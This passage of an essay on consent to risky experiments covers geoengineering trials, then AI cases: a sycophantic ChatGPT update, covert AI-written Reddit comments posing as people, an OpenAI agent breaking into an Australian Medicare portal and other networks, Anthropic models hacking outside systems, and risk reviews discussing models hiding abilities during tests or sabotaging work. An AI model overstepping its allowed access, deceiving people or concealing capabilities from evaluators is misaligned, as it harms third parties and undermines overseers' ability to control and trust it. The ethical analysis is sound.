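The start-up Stardust Solutions answers mainly to its investors. It has raised $75 million and wants to sell to governments, according to Young (2026) in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. Its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* cites a report that the company told investors in 2023 it had tried out "test particles" at low altitude.

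In late 2025 Talati could find no peer-reviewed research or public engagement by Stardust, and no outside oversight of the company. Stardust published its own safety guidelines in April 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). In May it described its technology in six studies that it planned to have peer-reviewed (Hiar, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). These disclosures are an improvement, but a company that hopes to earn billions from cooling the Earth has a financial interest in what its guidelines permit.

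So far, openness has not been a good strategy for getting a trial done. SCoPEx had a committee and years of public discussion but never flew. A British balloon project named SATAN released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere with little controversy. A small company called Make Sunsets has launched balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2023 and sells "cooling credits" to consumers. Talati reports that some scientists now wonder whether they should be less transparent, but she expects that would cause a worse backlash.

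### Objecting to where the research leads

The water from SPICE would have hurt nobody, and the Kiruna test would have released nothing. Similar releases have gone ahead when researchers gave them another purpose. A 2011 American experiment called E-PEACE studied how particles affect clouds over the ocean, and a project in the Alps called CLOUDLAB has seeded clouds since 2021. Neither team called its work geoengineering, though both projects are relevant to it. Some governance experts cited by SRM360 think that opponents react to the "symbolic act of going outside", because it makes geoengineering seem more real. Opponents fear that geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts or that one country will use it without asking the others, or they believe that people shouldn't interfere with nature on this scale. In Alameda, residents also worried about their health.

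Research ethics is inconsistent about objections to a study's purpose or long-term consequences. Volunteers may refuse to join a study for any reason, including dislike of its purpose. But an American review board should ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so it would not consider the Saami Council's warning about the technology. Neither rule was written for people who live near a balloon launch but are not research subjects.

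Purpose seems relevant because the trials are steps in a sequence. Reflective's plan leads openly from 10 tonnes to deliberate cooling, and could reach the decision about that last phase in 10 to 22 years, at a cost of $370 million to $1.36 billion. Between phases are "stage gates", where the work stops unless scientific uncertainty has fallen far enough. Reflective's criteria for passing a gate do not include consent, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled who decides. Each step also adds people with a stake in the next one, as the SPICE patent and Stardust's investors show, so someone who opposes deliberate cooling may have the best chance of stopping it at the first step.

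Still, this doesn't give the neighbours of a launch site any special authority. If the danger comes from cooling the planet, people in Kiruna face it no more than people in Lagos do. A trial may also show that a method doesn't work, which its opponents should welcome. Communities can reasonably refuse to host a project whose aim they reject, but their refusal determines only where the trial happens, and a much larger group should decide whether anyone runs it.

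### Asking the whole world

In 2009, Morrow and colleagues adapted the ethical principles of medical research to climate experiments, giving the fullest account so far of what seeking the global public's consent would involve. Their Principle of Respect requires researchers to secure that consent, in some appropriate form, before a large experiment begins. A second principle requires researchers to protect people's basic rights and distribute risks and benefits justly. A third requires them to make an experiment no longer, wider or stronger than they need to test its hypothesis.

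They admit that the analogy with medicine is imperfect, because nobody can take part in a climate experiment unless everybody does. Since they cannot require each person's consent, they suggest that consent given through national representatives may be enough. They argue that legitimacy plays the same role in collective decisions as consent does in individual ones. They count an institution as legitimate if it has the right to govern, whether or not people believe it does.

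To say when a global institution has this right, they borrow a three-part standard from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane:

1. Democratic states must consent to the institution and go on consenting.
2. It must not persist in violating human rights, must stick to its stated mission, and must do more good than any feasible alternative.
3. It must be open enough for outside groups to understand what it does, challenge it and penalise it when it fails.

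Morrow and colleagues add that the larger undemocratic states, such as China, should probably consent too, because so many people live in them. They consider the third part the most important. Even if every government voted to hand the decision to benevolent experts, the arrangement would be illegitimate if the public could not monitor and sanction those experts. They apply the standard only to experiments and say full deployment might need a stricter one.

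The proposal is demanding, but it relies on governments, which may represent their people badly. The Marshall Islanders' official guardian, which could have consented on their behalf, was the United States, the country testing the bombs. Steel's argument that legitimate states already speak for their communities would help only where states represent their people tolerably well. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that both governments and campaign groups may poorly represent the people most vulnerable to an experiment.

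It is also unclear what should happen if nearly every government agrees to a trial but the one with the most to lose refuses. Giving each state a veto would recreate Hansson's society of stalemates among governments, but without vetoes a majority could put one country's monsoon at risk without its consent.

Governments couldn't give fully informed consent either. Hofbauer (2023), in *Normative Uncertainty in Solar Climate Engineering Research Governance*, argues that research cannot remove all uncertainty, especially about regional effects, and that people will also disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable. He thinks the precautionary principle deals only with the missing facts, not with the disagreement over values. A government that agreed to a large test would therefore accept a risk for its citizens without knowing whether they would gain or lose.

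The Principle of Respect also does not apply to any trial attempted so far. Morrow and colleagues exclude small field tests, such as a single aeroplane releasing a few tonnes of particles. If they are right, the Harvard team did not need the world's consent to release a few kilograms of chalk. Excluding small tests is sensible as a rule about physical risk, but it does not answer people who objected for other reasons.

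### Other kinds of consent

*Consenting to Geoengineering* (Pak-Hang Wong, 2016) distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and observes that most writers on geoengineering assume the explicit kind. The other two are easier to obtain but are weaker evidence that people agree. Implied consent is inferred from what people do, and someone who has never heard of an experiment has done nothing that implies agreement to it. Hansson objects to hypothetical consent on the grounds that nobody has shown people would agree, and a researcher who has to guess may well assume they would because that answer is convenient.

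Francis and Lenzi (2026), in *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice*, put less weight on a single act of consent. They argue that this research resembles other high-risk research more than ordinary climate science, and so needs special institutions. Those institutions would owe a justification to people across the world, in different communities and in later generations. Francis and Lenzi also ask for justice as recognition, which broadly means treating groups as having a standing and a point of view of their own. The Kiruna dispute shows why this might matter even when a trial is harmless. The Saami had reason to feel slighted by researchers who planned a balloon launch in their homeland before speaking to them. But recognition doesn't settle what an institution should do when the groups it has recognised want opposite things, and no institution can consult people who aren't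 born yet.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) hold in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal when it comes from the primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This position has some force, because it looks bad for a country that has done much of the damage to forbid a possible remedy that others need.

But the argument is hard to apply. Countries emit greenhouse gases very unevenly, and so do the people within them. Sweden is a rich industrial country, but it would be odd to count its emissions against Saami reindeer herders. Children in high-emitting countries haven't contributed much either, and they will live with the results longest. Most countries are also not primary emitters, so their refusals would still stand. Several of them might have more to fear from a failed monsoon than from another decade of warming.

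### Who governs trials now

No international law prohibits outdoor research or even deployment, according to SRM360. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers have recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments, while allowing small ones under the right conditions. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that governance is lagging while states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage.

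In February 2026 four organisations announced a voluntary scheme, the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, and planned to launch it that July. They are the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Indian think tank CEEW, and DSG, a non-profit that Talati runs. According to AGU (2026), the scheme will include a charter of expected conduct, public disclosure of plans and funding, independent scientific review, and guidance on consulting people, including on free, prior and informed consent where Indigenous peoples are involved. ARIA intends to be the first institution to adopt it.

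DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform* states that the platform is not a regulator and that institutions can choose which tools to use. The platform will neither authorise nor prohibit research, but it may well improve the conduct of universities and public funders that want to be trusted. It cannot bind a company that prefers its own guidelines, and it gives the people exposed to a trial information but no power to stop the trial.

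American state legislatures do have that power. More than 30 states have considered banning solar geoengineering, and some, including Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, have done so. The bills often fail to distinguish it from cloud seeding, a decades-old way of encouraging rain, or from "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the weather. As in Key Haven, a refusal can count even if some of the people refusing have the facts wrong. But a state ban gives those people little protection from what they fear most, because particles released into the stratosphere elsewhere would drift over Florida regardless of its laws.

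### The risk of blocking trials

Supporters of research reply that refusing a trial also exposes people to risk. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the United Nations now acknowledges that the world cannot limit warming to 1.5°C. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, written for Reflective, Gruener (2026) argues that stratospheric aerosols may be one of very few ways to lower temperatures within a few decades, and that the world can neither dismiss nor embrace them casually. If aerosols would work, each year of delay exposes people to heat, drought and floods they might have been spared. Those people did not consent to the warming and had no vote in Alameda's decision.

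Another danger is that a government will use the technology in an emergency without knowing what it does. Current models disagree by more than a factor of two about how much cooling a tonne of material would produce. Reflective estimates that its first outdoor experiment could reduce this uncertainty by about a quarter, and the second by up to two-thirds. A desperate government could still act if trials were banned, but it and everyone else would have worse information.

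Opponents can answer that the research may make governments less willing to cut emissions, which would harm the same people it was supposed to help. Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a trial would weaken climate policy, or of how many people would die if a trial were delayed.

For trials as small as SCoPEx, the supporters have the better argument. The physical risk is close to nothing, the knowledge has some value, and any deployment would still require a separate decision. The organisers in Alameda should still have told the city beforehand, which would have taken little effort.

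The argument that farmers' exposure to warming justifies outdoor trials weakens as the trials grow. A test large enough to change rainfall could harm those same farmers, who might prefer the risks they already know. Their governments would have a stronger claim to be asked for consent than a Californian city council, but no existing body is in a position to ask them.

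## Releasing AI models to the public

Software companies face no obstacle comparable to the one that kept Harvard's balloon from flying. In April 2025 the American company OpenAI quietly updated the model that ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance. It withdrew the update about a week later, after enough people had posted about it online.

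A drug company that learned of a side effect by releasing a drug to the public would face accusations of experimenting on its customers. Whether a software release also counts as an experiment matters in practice because ethics review boards examine only research.

### New technology as an experiment on society

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer built into a pair of glasses, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a known design isn't. Introducing an experimental technology into society is in practice an experiment, even if nobody planned one, because some of its effects appear only once people use it, and by then the technology may be hard to get rid of.

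An engineering textbook first published in 1983 proposed informed consent as the test for such experiments. In reply, van de Poel repeats Hansson's point that this would give everyone affected a veto, and adds that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. The textbook suggested that a representative group could consent for people with similar interests and exposure. But requiring the group to be unanimous would give each member a veto, and it is doubtful that a majority vote would count as informed consent.

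He proposes 16 conditions instead. People should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it. Because a majority might approve something that sacrifices a few people, he also asks for protection of the vulnerable, a fair distribution of hazards, and compensation for irreversible harm. Many of the other conditions are precautions, such as scaling up gradually, monitoring the effects and being ready to stop.

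OpenAI released the April 2025 update with little notice and without approval from any democratic body, though it quickly rolled the update back. Users could withdraw by closing their accounts, but a user's child had no way to avoid the harm if that parent stopped taking vital medicine.

The definition covers many inventions, and van de Poel admits that the line is hard to draw, so calling a release an experiment doesn't show that it is wrong. The label does suit AI companies better than most manufacturers, such as car makers, which can't watch every journey and rebuild the car overnight. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* in Issues in Science and Technology, describes software as a "continual beta", an unfinished version that companies keep changing while they watch people use it.

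### The Facebook mood study

Most releases fall outside the American research rules, since a company releases a product to sell it and not to add to general knowledge. The company can give a chatbot to millions of people without consulting a review board, while a professor who gave the same chatbot to 50 students in order to publish the effects would normally have to consult one.

Facebook's study of moods fell between these two cases. For a week in January 2012, the company altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds, the stream of posts from friends. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread through a social network. The software hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users and a share of those containing negative words from others. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90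 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user.

The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percent and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 percent. The effects were tiny, but the three researchers calculated that effects of this size across the whole network would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

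The paper stated that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". Journalists found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to examine the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but it accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Each decision about the rules was defensible, but together they left the experiment without independent ethics review. Nobody asked for the consent of the friends whose posts disappeared from the feeds either, and one of them could have been looking for support.

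The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought much of the outrage was misplaced. Facebook adjusts its feed constantly, and if it had hidden sad posts from everybody without measuring the effect, few people would have objected. Meyer called this the "A/B illusion", after A/B testing, the industry's term for comparing two versions of a product. She was right that measuring the effects of a risky change is better than making the change without measuring them. But her argument also counts against rules that apply only when somebody sets out to learn something, because they reward a company for not measuring the effects of its changes, much as the *Allen* ruling rewarded the Atomic Energy Commission for not testing milk.

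### Covert AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments, without disclosing that a machine had written them, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments, which came from 33 automated accounts. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best, and the system published it after a random delay. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In 43 percent of the comments, the fictitious author claimed a personal identity, such as that of a lawyer or a trauma counsellor.

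An ethics committee reviewed this study and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The forum required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers broke that rule because they thought disclosure would make the test unrealistic. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from general arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely stated that those users had given informed consent.

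The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. A draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments, but the team decided not to publish it.

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare such work with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*. They note that an American review board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it. The Zurich team could fairly argue that their study was impracticable without a waiver, but it is much harder to argue that a machine posing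 as a rape survivor to strangers carries only minimal risk.

The committee's advice also left out third parties. The Zika panel wanted volunteers kept apart until they could no longer infect anyone, but the Zurich comments appeared in about 1,500 public threads, where they could persuade anyone who read them, including people who never posted. A marketing firm that ran the same campaign to sell a product would also have broken the forum's rules, but it wouldn't have needed an ethics committee's review.

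### Whether using a product amounts to consent

AI companies could answer that their users consent by using the product, since nobody has to open a chatbot and anyone can stop. The states now suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so many people evidently find it worth using.

People's use of an AI model is good evidence that they expect to benefit, but weaker evidence that they accept the risks, because they would have to know roughly what the risks are. People who used ChatGPT in April 2025 had accepted its terms before OpenAI changed the model. Some users are children, since OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18. Refusing is also getting harder. Taylor points out that companies are building generative AI into the base layers of other software, so people may use it without having chosen to.

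Clearer terms and better warnings would fix some of the problems with users' consent, but they wouldn't help third parties. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms can't consent for a person they later harm with its help, however many people accept them.

Companies have a better argument in Hansson's idea of a fair system of risk-taking, which doesn't depend on consent. Such a system may justify ordinary risks among people who use AI, as it does among drivers. It covers people who don't use AI only if they benefit in some other way, perhaps through better medicine. Drivers also have to carry insurance and pass a test, and the public can see roughly how many people cars kill.

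### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, broke into an Australian government website. The site published statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

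OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the models that OpenAI sells.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
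|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been informed | 92 |
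| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

The harm was small, since the files held totals and no individual's medical data. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had read personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the company acknowledged that "our models took actions we did not intend". Marles compared the portal's security to a low fence, but said the problem was that nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

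Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Officials added to the delay by leaving the email unread for a day and a half, but 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI sent it. The company found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which helps to explain the first 54 days but not the next 29. The government announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the law and why Australian agencies hadn't noticed the breach. Shortly before the disclosure, OpenAI had said it was introducing a new system for investigating and publishing such incidents.

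Services Australia had not accepted any terms of use, and OpenAI couldn't have asked it to consent to this intrusion because OpenAI didn't know the agent would go there. The planners of the bomb tests, by contrast, knew which islands lay nearby. An American review board would probably have found no human subjects in Australia, since the agent collected no information about identifiable people. The exposure didn't depend on a release, because OpenAI was still using the agent internally.

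In another such case, an "experimental" OpenAI model entered several networks in July and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). In August, 15 American states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

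### The state lawsuits of 2026

Most of the harms that American states have sued over are harms to users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office (2026), *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. These states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (summarised in Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

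OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Its version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Figures about typical use don't refute the allegations, which concern a minority of users who came to serious harm, but the states still have to prove that ChatGPT caused that harm.

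The suits bear on the argument that use amounts to consent. If a company misled people about the risks, their acceptance of the terms was not informed. But a claim that OpenAI deceived its customers does little to help third parties, who were never customers. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports Florida's allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan several killings, whose victims need not have used it. Florida also sues for negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and neither claim requires the injured person to have bought anything.

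An attorney general represents all of a state's residents, whether or not they use ChatGPT, so these suits give third parties a kind of representation after the event. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would protect everyone, but it is a lot to ask of a state consumer protection court.

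### Consent in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to treating AI testing like medical research. Article 60 covers companies that test certain high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, in real conditions before selling them. The company must submit a plan to a national authority, normally finish within six months, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires each subject's informed consent. The company must tell subjects the test's purpose, its length and any inconvenience it may cause, and they can withdraw without giving a reason. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test has no negative effect on the subjects. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing tests in real conditions for AI in more kinds of product, including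 machinery and medical devices, without changing Article 61.

The Act defines a subject as somebody who takes part in the test, so, as under the Common Rule, a bystander whom the system endangers has no right to refuse. The Act also stops requiring consent once the company puts the system on the market, even though a release usually exposes far more people than a test. This makes some sense for high-risk systems, because the maker must first show that they meet the Act's safety requirements. Most chatbots are not classed as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must instead assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

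The Act does give third parties the right to complain to a national authority about a suspected violation. It is unclear whether this would help in a case like the Medicare breach, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An internal agent with access to the live internet does not clearly fit either category.

### Disclosure in California and New York

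California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not mention consent from users or anyone else. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

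These laws give third parties information, and in California third parties can also report an incident to the emergency office. They can't block a release, and neither law lets an injured person sue under it. Only the state can seek penalties. The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California it mostly requires death, injury or a sign of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that yields health statistics would probably not count. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to notify California's government but not Australia's.

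Dai and colleagues propose a wider reporting channel, modelled partly on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Anyone affected by an AI system, including relatives of users, could report a bad experience, and whoever ran the scheme would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. This would catch problems that never go viral. But it relies on people knowing that something has happened to them, and Services Australia didn't know until it received OpenAI's email.

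## Training more capable AI when nobody can state the risk

An AI company can endanger outsiders as soon as a capable model starts running. During training, models attempt huge numbers of tasks, sometimes with internet access. Staff then test the models and use them to write code and do research before the public gets access. A rule about product releases would not have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because that agent was not for sale.

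Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has had similar accidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems while Claude's hacking ability was being tested. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access to the real internet, and they lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into released versions. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

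The disasters people fear most are much larger. Thieves could steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use its access inside the company to sabotage their work. Models that do AI research could speed up development so much that nobody has time to check the results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a catastrophe is more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. This claim covers the misalignment Anthropic knows of and any that appears only in certain situations. If Anthropic is right, a safety check on the day of release comes too late for the main danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that the check itself also exposes people to risk. Somebody should make sure a model isn't dangerously good at manipulating people before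 testers talk to it, but companies rely on those testers to find out.

### Why estimates of catastrophe differ so much

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a global ban on advanced AI. Yet Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

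These estimates are partly about different AI systems. Bowman and his colleagues assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while the higher figures cover AI that nobody has built yet. So someone can consistently believe that today's models are safe and that their successors will probably kill us.

People disagree even when they are estimating the same risk, and they have little evidence that could settle the question. Physicists assessing colliders could look at cosmic rays, and virologists had an accident record, though a poor one. AI researchers have no natural example of superintelligence to study. Earlier models haven't caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that a more capable one won't.

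Häggström gives two reasons why testing is of limited help: no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Users were also still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after OpenAI released it in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI had judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and had called for further research. Häggström compares this to the last lines of the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, who could at least calculate how much energy the air would lose.

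### What Anthropic claims and what METR concluded

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low". It argues that its models probably aren't concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. It supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their behaviour.

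The weakest layer concerns what would happen if this last claim were wrong. Anthropic says only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route could be as high as 0.4 percent. If the words mean 0.01 percent and 90 percent, it is at most one in 100,000. Both readings fit ordinary English, but the resulting risks differ by a factor of 400. As with the collider reports, most of the danger comes from the chance that the argument for safety is mistaken, and Anthropic acknowledges several ways it could be. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

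METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the models are safe weakens with each more capable model Anthropic trains.

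This October review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July carried a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

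Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since faster competitors could add to the danger. But much of the withheld evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to combine it.

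### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may not be an overwhelming reason to stop, though many people would say it is. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and says that building superintelligence is more like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

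An operation might kill a patient with severe heart disease, but without it they will probably die within months. Everyone alive is in a similar position over a longer period, because ageing and disease will kill us if nothing else does. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people who want to stop AI have to count the deaths it would have prevented.

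His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

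(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom also gives a version that allows for life becoming better as well as longer. The table applies it to several assumptions.

| Years left if the launch succeeds | Quality of life afterwards | Launching pays if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as now | 97% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 98.6% |
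| 60 | Same as now | 33% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 41 | Same as now | 2.4% |

Even a single extra year of life would justify a 2.4 percent risk of killing everyone, if life expectancy were all that mattered.

Bostrom's 97 percent figure is the break-even point in a model that leaves out most of what people care about. He does not recommend taking that gamble, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Later versions of the model allow for the fact that most people value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. These changes lead to more caution, but in many of the model's results the best time to launch is still within a few years.

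### How long to wait

A heart patient who waits for a better surgeon may die before the operation. Delaying an AI launch involves a similar tradeoff in Bostrom's timing models, where safety research gradually makes the launch less dangerous but people keep dying in the meantime. A person with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk of death, waiting a year helps only if research cuts that risk to about 18 percent or less.

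The best delay in these models is usually a few years at most. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If research makes almost no difference to the risk, waiting achieves nothing, and the best choice in these models is to launch at once or, if the risk is extreme, never to launch.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that stage, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Tests would help decide when to end the pause, but only if the people in charge were willing to act on bad results.

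He also lists ways an earlier or badly designed pause could make things worse. Research might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress after the pause would be sudden. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become oppressive, or the pause might never end.

Bostrom's case is stronger than readers might infer from its most startling number. The people who would die during a delay are as real as the people an accident would kill, and many of them are poor or already ill. He argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should tolerate more risk, because those people have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy person in a rich country could easily be too cautious on their behalf.

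The case depends on superintelligence being the only available treatment for ageing. Bostrom concedes that waiting much longer could make sense if medicine or more limited AI produced an effective therapy first.

### Counting only people who are alive

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who exist now and leaves future generations for later work. This greatly affects the result, because if humanity dies out, the model gives no weight to all the people who would have lived if it had survived.

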